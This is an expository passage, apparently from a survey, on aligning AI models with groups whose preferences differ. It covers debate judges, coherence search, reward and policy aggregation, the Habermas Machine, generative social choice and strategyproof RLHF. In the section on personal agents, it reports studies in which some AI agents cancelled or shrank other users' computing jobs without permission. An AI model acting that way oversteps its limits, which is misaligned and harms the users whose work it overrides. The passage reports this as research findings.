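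Using a panel of judges is the most obvious fix, but it helps less with differences in values than with bias. Irving and colleagues suggested reducing bias by taking a majority vote of several judges or giving better judges more weight. But majority voting increases the majority's advantage, as it does with annotators' labels. The side arguing for expansion wins 60% of debates before one random judge and about 75% before 11. Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes avoids this, but it gives them the same incentives on average as a single random judge.

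A panel is more useful if the developer keeps each judge's verdict. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) describes a method that estimates a shared ranking and how each judge departs from it. The method improved predictions of new comparisons on four datasets of AI evaluations. As with jury learning, a developer could use these estimates to report a split among the judges or to give some judges more say. But the debaters still need a single reward to train on, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts.

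The developer could instead limit debate to facts. Debaters would argue about how much a plan would reduce pollution and how many people would lose access, and the council would decide how to weigh the two. This is probably the best option for now, because the experiments have tested debate on this kind of question. Its main weakness is that choosing which facts to debate involves values. A debate that covers pollution in detail and never mentions parking would favour one side, even if every statement were true.

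Many questions also mix facts and values that are hard to separate in advance. Irving and colleagues let a debater admit ignorance and win by showing that the question is too hard to answer. A similar rule could reward a debater for showing that only a disagreement about values remains, and the question would then go to the council. The judge would have to reject this claim when the facts are still in dispute, or debaters could use it to avoid every difficult question.

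### Finding a group's values without a judge

Coherence maximisation avoids the need for a judge by drawing on what a pretrained model has already learned about people. The idea is that someone's opinions tend to fit together, so a model can guess a set of answers by looking for the set that fits together best. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the label for question x<sub>i</sub>, the method looks for labels that maximise

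$$\sum_i \log P\big(\ell_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other questions and their labels}\big)$$

where P is the model's own probability. It starts with random labels, proposes changes and mostly keeps those that raise the total. It accepts some changes for the worse early on, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran this search separately for many personas, such as a country, a political affiliation or a style of conversation. They then put the labelled questions into a model's prompt as examples and tested it on new questions about the same persona. With Llama-3.1-70B, the results were about as good as with labels from people:

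| Test | Labels from coherence | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions by country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinions by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred conversation style | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Political answers, scored by an AI judge out of 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The coherence of the labels mattered as well as their accuracy. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that just as many were correct but the set was no longer coherent, accuracy fell by about eight points on both opinion surveys.

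This procedure transfers to groups without a new algorithm, since the same search runs once for each persona. But it works better for some groups than others. The examples gave no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and made predictions for Brazil worse. One small model did worse with them on three of the four tests. Mahbub and colleagues found that, for groups that are rare in the pretraining data, human labels for the questions the model was least certain about improved predictions more than the same number of labels for arbitrary questions.

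The evidence that the method serves whole groups is weaker. The opinion surveys counted the group's most common answer as the right one, so a model could score perfectly and still miss every minority view within a country. The search also treats a group as if it were one person with consistent opinions, which can be wrong even when every member is consistent. Suppose a city has three equal camps. The first thinks that traffic seriously harms health, that serious harm would justify closing streets, and that the streets should therefore close. The second accepts that the harm is serious but doesn't think it would justify closures. The third thinks serious harm would justify closures but doesn't believe the harm is serious. Two-thirds of residents accept each premise, but two-thirds reject the conclusion. A search for answers that fit together would tend to change one of those three majority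 answers, even though all three correctly report what most residents think.

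## Where in the pipeline to combine people's views

The search for answers that fit together goes wrong because it combines the residents' answers before searching. It would work for each of the three camps separately, because each camp's opinions are consistent. Running it once per camp and then counting the conclusions would correctly show that two-thirds of residents oppose closing the streets.

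Developers aligning a model can similarly combine people's views in the labels, the rewards, the policies or the responses that users see, or they can give each person a separate model instead. A group that writes a constitution together combines its views before anyone labels a response.

### One disagreement, five outcomes

Suppose Maya and Tom value three responses like this:

| Response | Maya | Tom | Average |
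|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

What they get depends on where the developer combines their views:

| Stage | Response | Value to each | If Maya's scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whatever the reference policy gives | 0.53, if it gives all three equally often | No change |
| Rewards | C | 0.6 | A, which is worth nothing to Tom |
| Policies | A or B at random | 0.5 on average | No change |
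| Responses at run time | Depends on the system | Varies | Varies |
| None | A for Maya, B for Tom | 1 | No change |

If neither Maya nor Tom makes mistakes, their pooled labels split 50/50 on every pair, so the reward model gives all three responses the same score. Mistakes would help separate the scores. With β at 5, Maya picks C over A by mistake 12% of the time, but Tom picks A over C only 5% of the time, so C wins 54% of their pooled comparisons with A.

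Averaging two separate reward models finds the compromise. Training two policies and picking one at random for each question doesn't, because neither policy would ever give C. (Averaging the two models' parameters would behave more like averaging the rewards.)

However, C's win depends on Maya's and Tom's rewards being on the same scale. If Maya's rewards double to 2, 0 and 1.2, the averages become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, so A wins. Her rewards can double without any change in her feelings, because more careful labelling also makes the learned gaps larger.

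The later a developer combines people's views, the more of the pipeline works on one person's data at a time. The Bradley-Terry model can then hold at every step before the views are combined, while it often can't hold for pooled labels. But the guarantees for one person don't cover the combining step.

### Combining rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn a reward function for each person. As in other personalised reward models, people share most of what the model learns: there is one description of the responses, and each person has a short list of weights on it. To combine N people's rewards for a response, the developer chooses a number α and calculates

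$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

This approaches the ordinary average as α approaches zero, the lowest reward as α becomes very negative, and the highest reward as α becomes very large. Raising α therefore shifts priority from the worst-off person to the most enthusiastic one. For Maya and Tom, C wins when α is below about 0.82.

A negative α also makes the result less sensitive to Maya's scale. At α = −1, C still beats A after her rewards double, by 0.86 to 0.57. But a negative α has the same weakness as MaxMin-RLHF. Adding ten to all of Maya's rewards makes Tom's favourite, B, win, even though this change would not affect the ranking under an ordinary average.

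The method also needs more comparisons from each person than pooling does. Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one for the combined reward. Part of that bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, but another part shrinks only as each person supplies more comparisons. Under this guarantee, recruiting more people can't make up for asking each of them only one or two questions.

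Their experiments mostly tested whether separate reward models predict people's choices. They used the five annotators who had labelled the most Reddit summaries, with 5,373 comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B, personalised reward models and models for two clusters of annotators were both significantly more accurate than a single shared one. To illustrate the combining step, the researchers merged rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence instead of rewards for different people, and published sample outputs without measuring which were better. There is therefore little evidence yet about how well the procedure serves a group.

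Combining rewards or opinions can also give people a reason to lie. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, each labeller divides 100% between two answers. The rule takes the lowest figure anyone gave each answer, then rescales the two figures to total 100%. One labeller favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second by 80 to 20. If they are all honest, the first answer gets 33%. The lone labeller can raise that to 60%, their true preference, by claiming to favour it by 87 to 13. Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for the harm their reports do to everyone else, which makes honesty the best strategy in theory, but charging a chatbot's users for their ratings would be awkward.

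Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them. Suppose the reference policy gives C only 1% of the time and splits the rest between A and B. With the averaged rewards, the trained policy gives C less than 3% of the time at λ = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 0.01.

### Combining policies

Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for them. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) therefore look for rules that ignore scale. For each person, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies, including those that choose at random, that the person likes less. Their Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total score across people. Another rule, based on what they call quantile fairness, picks the policy with the highest minimum score.

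Both rules would choose C for Maya and Tom at any scale. Maya and Tom each prefer C to 60% of all possible policies, and prefer an even chance of A or B to about 42%. If C were worth 0.45 to each person, both rules would choose the even chance instead.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their reward scales varied at random. The table shows each person's benefit on a scale from 0 (the worst policy for them) to 1 (the best).

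| Rule | Inequality (Gini index) | Geometric mean of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 |

A Gini index of zero means everyone benefits equally, and the geometric mean is close to zero if anyone gets almost nothing. The rules that ignore scale did far better on both measures, but the measures also ignore scale. If the people with larger rewards really cared more, it would be reasonable to give them more of the inspector's time.

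Even though the simulation had only 243 possible states, the researchers had to sample 500,000 policies to estimate each person's ranking. Doing this for a language model would be much harder. A developer could apply the rules to a shortlist of trained models, but the result would then depend on the shortlist, just as a response's Borda score depends on the other candidates.

Nobody gains by lying when one person's policy is picked at random, an advantage not claimed for these rules. Maya's report matters only if she is drawn, and an honest report then gets her exactly what she wants. Social choice theorists call this rule a random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses it by describing models in terms of their effects on people.

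They assume that each person's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features, φ, and that the model repeatedly chooses between two responses, y and y′. If π(y) is the chance that it picks y, and v<sub>n</sub> is the list of weights that person n puts on the features, the model's impact q and its benefit to that person are

$$q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi(y)-\phi(y')\big)\big(\pi(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big], \qquad U_n = v_n \cdot q$$

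A model's impact is how much more of each feature it delivers than a coin toss would. Suppose a model's impact is 0.3 on brevity and −0.1 on caution. Someone who weights brevity at 1 and caution at 2 gets a benefit of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

Each person's benefit depends on the model only through q, so developers can compare rules for combining preferences without examining the details of each model. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average benefit each person gets from a random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. A developer therefore wouldn't have to keep thousands of personal models running.

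But a random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so there is no limit to how much of the possible benefit it can lose. If 90% of people prefer one response by 0.01 and 10% prefer the other by 1, a random dictatorship gives the majority's choice 90% of the time, which is worse on average than a coin toss. The researchers fitted preferences to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They found no pattern this extreme, and the loss was limited.

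Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled RLHF has the same average impact as picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice. Their model answers with the probabilities that it learned from the labels. Training can still almost eliminate a minority's view because policy training with λ at 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power. So pooling the labels can work as a fairly even-handed lottery, but policy training then moves the outcome closer to majority rule. Their proof assumes that the features capture what people care about and that users ask the same mix of questions as the labellers saw.

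Pooled RLHF, random dictatorship (which gives everyone an equal chance of deciding) and maximizing total benefit each left some of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset worse off than a coin toss would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit could prevent this, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The guarantee reduced the average benefit, mainly because meeting the minimum for a small number of people greatly reduced the benefit to others.

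### Combining responses at run time

Developers can also keep people's views separate until a user asks something. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues (2024) add a pool of smaller models to a general-purpose one, each trained on text from a different community. When a question comes in, the community models respond to it, and the large model uses their responses in one of three ways. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which reuses the method with AI-written personas in place of community models, describes them as follows:

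- To present the range of views, the large model summarises all the responses.
- To follow a stated perspective, it picks the most relevant response and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population's shares, it works out how likely each answer is given each response, then averages those probabilities using the communities' weights.

These modes would give Maya and Tom quite different results. A summary would explain the cases for A and B to both of them. Following a stated perspective could give each of them their favourite, as long as the system picked the right perspective. Averaging the probabilities would give A and B half the time each, the same as picking a policy at random.

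The main benefit is that a developer can add a neglected community by training one small model, without retraining the large one or even having access to its parameters. Feng and colleagues report improvements across several models and datasets, although their six evaluation schemes only model the three pluralistic objectives and don't show that members of those communities were happier with the answers. The system also has to run every community model on each question, but Feng and colleagues argue that a few models with 7 billion parameters add little computation when the large model has hundreds of billions.

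Combining views this late also gives the large model a lot of control over what the summary includes. It could leave out a community's main point even if the community model expressed that point well.

### Giving everyone their own agent

Separate models did best for Maya and Tom because Maya's answer had no effect on Tom. But AI agents also book appointments and spend money, so what one person's agent does often affects other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when people's agents have to share something.

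They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In each scenario, several users made requests that couldn't all be met in full, though reasonable compromises were available. The researchers compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message one another. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. These are the results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

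| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For the budget and the queue, the figures are percentages of the most valuable outcome possible. For the clinic, they measure how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the team. When agents couldn't message one another, teams achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value from the computing budget.

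Most of these failures look like agents doing nothing or missing information they had been sent, rather than fighting hard for their own users. As teams sharing the budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view only 47–67% of the time. However, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group score doesn't mean that users would have been happy with how their agents got it.

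The team's disadvantage may come partly from having many agents, regardless of how many people they serve. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams working on a single project also behaved less safely than one agent, largely because each agent was less likely to take responsibility for problems. Comparing Paliskara and colleagues' teams with equally large teams that serve one user would show how much of the gap comes from serving several.

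Personal agents can also be too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The agents all had the same warning and underlying model, so they tended to make the same mistake.

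Paliskara and colleagues found ways to close the gap. On the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked everyone's jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but the largest teams did not. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information raised the teams' success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a check that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it.

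Some of these fixes require deciding whose work should come first, which using separate agents seemed to avoid. For example, a lead that ranks jobs by value needs a rule for comparing one user's job with another's. The researchers assigned those values themselves, so the experiment didn't test what happens when users disagree about whose work matters most.

### Matching the stage to the decision

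Pooling labels makes sense when people share a standard, such as whether a program works, because most disagreements are then mistakes. It also takes the fewest resources and works even if each person makes only one comparison.

When everyone has to live with one decision, such as a city's street plan, combining rewards or ranking whole policies is better, because these methods can find a compromise that is nobody's favourite. The developer should average rewards only with good reason to think that people's scales are comparable. Otherwise, a rule that ignores scale is safer, even though it also ignores real differences in how much people care.

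Picking between policies at random suits a system that answers many similar questions, especially if people might exaggerate to get their way.

Combining responses at run time is the natural choice for a public information service, whose users may want to know what other people think. It also suits groups that change often, since developers can replace one community's model without changing the others.

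Separate models are best for private matters, but an agent's task can stop being private partway through. A resident's assistant can draft a letter about car-free streets without consulting anyone. If it then applies for one of the last ten parking permits, the city needs a rule for deciding whose application comes first.

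## Problems that arise only with groups, and the methods made for them

The city needs a rule for allocating its last ten parking permits only because several residents want them. Some other tasks arise only with groups. A mediator helps people agree with each other, and a proportional list of statements represents the range of opinions in a group, so one person needs neither. An AI system's only principal gains nothing by exaggerating their preferences, because there is nobody to outvote.

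Researchers have built methods for all of these tasks by combining language models with ideas from economics and voting theory. Halpern and colleagues call some of this work "AI for social choice", because the AI helps a group reach a decision. That decision could then become the target for aligning another system.

### Writing a statement that opponents accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that people with opposing views would endorse. Their system has four steps:

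1. Four or five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit.
2. The language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, given what that person wrote.
4. A welfare function, a formula from economics, combines the predictions into one score per candidate, and the group sees the candidate with the highest score.

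For n people, the welfare function is

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\gamma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

where u<sub>i</sub> is person i's predicted agreement and γ (any value from zero up, except 1) sets how much the developer wants to avoid leaving anyone dissatisfied. Like Park and colleagues' formula for combining rewards, it ranges from the ordinary average, at γ = 0, towards the lowest rating as γ grows.

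Most of the training follows the standard pipeline. Participants rated statements for quality and agreement on seven-point scales. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on the statements with high quality ratings, and turned the agreement ratings into comparisons to train the reward model. The reward model is personalised by taking a person's written opinion as an extra input, instead of their past choices. The researchers picked the best of the 16 candidates instead of using reinforcement learning.

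The study involved 3,211 people in the United Kingdom. They preferred the system's statements more than 70% of the time over those of a model that had only been prompted, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinion written by a group member. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements didn't win approval just by being vague.

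Choosing among candidates by each person's predicted agreement also beat using the fine-tuned model alone. But switching between welfare functions made no reliable difference to either the average rating or the lowest one, perhaps because the 16 candidates were too similar for the choice of function to matter.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

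The new system replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. It turns each person's predicted preferences into a ranking of the candidate statements, then applies a voting rule under which similar statements don't split the vote. Because the system uses rankings, nobody has to decide whether one person's score of 6 means the same as another's. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new candidates. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

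To compare the system with people, the researchers made one random member of each of 75 groups a mediator, gave them some training, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat skilled ones. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

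Discussion through the machine left groups less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share entirely on one side rose from 23% to 39%. The lead didn't change when other participants only read and rated each other's opinions. However, groups also seemed to converge when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation more than from AI.

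Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system favoured majorities, using a numerical representation of the text to estimate how far each statement leaned towards each side. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in only 20–26%. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, as deliberation intends. But they may instead have given way to a well-written compromise, in which case a developer who used the result as an alignment target would miss some of the original disagreement.

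The system also worked with a representative sample of 200 people in an online citizens' assembly. Separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions, including prison numbers and asylum policy, but not on Brexit.

*A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter by Spang and Coeckelbergh responding to the study, raises the problem that some participants have more to lose than others. In the street plan example, the simulated election gives each participant one equal vote, but a resident who can't walk far may have much more at stake than one who would like a quieter road. Equal votes also depend on equally good predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in a dialect, it will in effect cast the wrong votes for them.

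*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. The Habermas Machine does little for these relationships, since participants write to it privately and never talk to one another. This matters more when residents have to live with the decision than when a developer only wants a statement to train a model on.

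### Representing a population with a few statements

Some disagreements have no acceptable compromise, so *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) summarises a population's opinions in several statements, each representing an equal share of the people.

Their fairness guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, each person i gets matched to one statement, ω(i), and each statement has about n/k people. The list fails the test if there is a group S of at least n/k people, some other statement y and a rating t such that

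$$u_i(y) \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < t \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

If a group is big enough to deserve its own statement and all its members rate their assigned statements below t, there should be no statement that they would all rate at t or above.

The method asks a language model for two things: a prediction of how a given person would rate a given statement, and a new statement that a given number of people would all rate as highly as possible. It then builds the list as follows:

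1. Ask for the statement that does best with some n/k of the people, judged by the lowest rating among them.
2. Match that statement to the n/k people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with everyone who remains until there are k statements.

Suppose the city has 100 residents and wants five statements, each representing 20 people. Fifty residents favor broad expansion, 30 favor exemptions and 20 favor current access. If everyone likes their own camp's position best, two statements will be for broad expansion, one for exemptions and one for current access. That leaves ten supporters of expansion and ten of exemptions, and the last statement is whatever those 20 can best agree on.

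The equal shares matter because, as *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) points out, a weaker guarantee would allow one statement for a position and one against it, however lopsided opinion was. A reader would then wrongly infer that opinion was evenly split. The paper also extends the method to statements of different lengths and costs.

Fish and colleagues prove that their method always meets the guarantee if the language model answers perfectly. The proof covers every possible statement, including those nobody has written. But the model has to consider everyone's opinions at once, which is impractical for a large population. They show that if the model considers smaller groups instead, the number of requests can grow exponentially in the worst case. If people's preferences have a reasonably simple structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend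 on the size of the population.

Real models don't answer perfectly. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It wrote good statements for groups of people with similar views but struggled to identify such groups, so the researchers used a standard clustering algorithm to find them.

The researchers tried the full method on abortion policy. One sample of 100 US residents described their views, and the system produced five statements: three clearly pro-choice, one pro-life and one in between. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

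A single prompt asking GPT-4o for five statements did almost as well, with a figure of 78. The researchers also checked each list for groups whose members would all be better served by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the new method's list and nine for the simple prompt's, and a violation would need 20. This slightly favours the new method, but the check covered only five alternative statements for each list.

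*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The guarantee applies to an ideal model, though, so a city would still have to check the list of statements the method produces. Fish and colleagues suggest also letting participants vote on each other's statements, and adopting the list only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the guarantee.

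### When raters exaggerate

All these methods are easier to trust if people report their views honestly. Paid annotators have little reason to lie about which answer they like, but residents choosing how their city's chatbot behaves might have a reason to.

Annotators can gain by labelling dishonestly when their labels are pooled, even if each label records only which of two responses is better. In the earlier case, 60% of annotators rank response A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A reward model trained on all the labels scores B highest. If everyone in the majority pretends to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. With λ at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, the trained model then gives A about 93% of the time, whereas honest labels led it to give B about 95% of the time.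 A would still win if only slightly more than a third of the majority lied in this way.

One person can have much more influence if the developer learns a separate reward function for each rater and adds them up. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who values only humour and one who values only caution. A balanced response scores ½ for humour and ½ for caution, and a funny one scores ¾ for humour and 0 for caution. If both raters are honest, the balanced response wins by 1 to ¾, and the rater who values humour gets a reward of ½. If that rater claims to dislike caution as much as they like humour, the balanced response's total drops to ½ and the funny response wins. The dishonest rater then gets ¾ and the other gets nothing.

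A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater who claims to care enormously about a feature nobody values can make the result almost worthless to everyone.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof version of RLHF with k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic theorem that any strategyproof voting rule without randomness either lets one voter always decide or can only choose between two options. With ten raters, the one who decides might pick a response worth 1 to them and nothing to the others over a response worth almost 1 to all ten.

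### Taking the median instead of the average

To escape this result, the researchers assume that a policy can raise or lower each feature of its responses independently. Their method then has three steps:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to each rater's own comparisons. This gives a weight for each feature and a range of plausible values around it.
2. Combine the raters by taking the median weight for each feature.
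3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the plausible ranges.

The median protects these weights as it protects ratings, because someone whose weight is already below the median can't lower the median by exaggerating. When features are independent, the policy depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so a rater can't gain by giving up one feature to get more of another. Real features are rarely independent. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

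The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can still give someone a small reason to lie. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. The average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most an amount that grows in line with

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

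Adding raters shrinks the left-hand term but enlarges the right-hand one. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the right-hand term the same. That is far more than the two comparisons per person that can help reveal how strongly people feel. With one rater, the left-hand term disappears and the guarantee matches the usual one for RLHF, so both the extra term and the factor of k come from serving a group.

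The formula leaves out another drawback. The proof needs the median to approach the average as the number of raters grows, which happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average. But suppose 60% of people put a weight of 0.1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of −1 on it. The median stays at 0.1 however many people take part, while the average is −0.34. The policy would provide as much of the feature as possible, although people would be better off on average with as little as possible. This happens because the median ignores sincere strong feelings along with exaggerated ones.

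### Random dictatorship and honest labels

Following a randomly chosen person's wishes is strategyproof without the assumption about independent features. In their August 2026 paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that settling each choice between two responses by majority vote is also strategyproof, as is any other voting rule in which extra support for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it. These rules use only which response a person prefers, so claiming to feel more strongly changes nothing. The analysis starts from people's reported preferences and does not cover how to estimate them from noisy labels, which the median method tries to handle.

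The paper also proves that pooled RLHF is itself strategyproof if raters make no mistakes and users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw. This result differs from the example in which the majority gained by lying about B and C because the model uses what it learns differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities learned from the labels. Given random pairs of A, B and C, it would choose A 40% of the time whether or not the majority lied. The lie would only cut B's share from 47% to 27% and raise C's from 13% to 33%, which is worse for the majority.

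A small λ drowns out minorities and also gives people a reason to misreport what they want. It makes policy training concentrate on the response with the highest score, so which response comes first matters a great deal, and people can benefit from lying to change it.

### What these methods reuse

| Method | Parts reused from AI alignment | Parts from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on comparisons | A welfare function from economics |
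| Habermas Machine | Supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on comparisons | A voting rule, and a procedure from human mediation |
| Generative social choice | An existing chatbot model, with no further training | A representation guarantee from the theory of elections, and clustering |
| Median-based learning | Bradley-Terry reward models, policy optimisation | A median rule and incentive constraints from mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when people act in their own interest |
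| Random dictatorship in one model | The Bradley-Terry model of choice | A lottery over voters, and incentive constraints |

The reused parts mostly predict what people want or write text that they might accept, and these jobs are much the same for one person as for many. A defender of the simple thesis could treat the welfare function as another choice of the rule F, which turns everyone's scores into a group score. The other imports are harder to fit into that thesis. Balanced justified representation is a property of a whole list, so a developer can't achieve it by scoring statements one at a time. Strategyproofness depends on what people would have reported under a given rule, and a developer who has only the finished labels can't tell whether the rule gave people a reason to lie.
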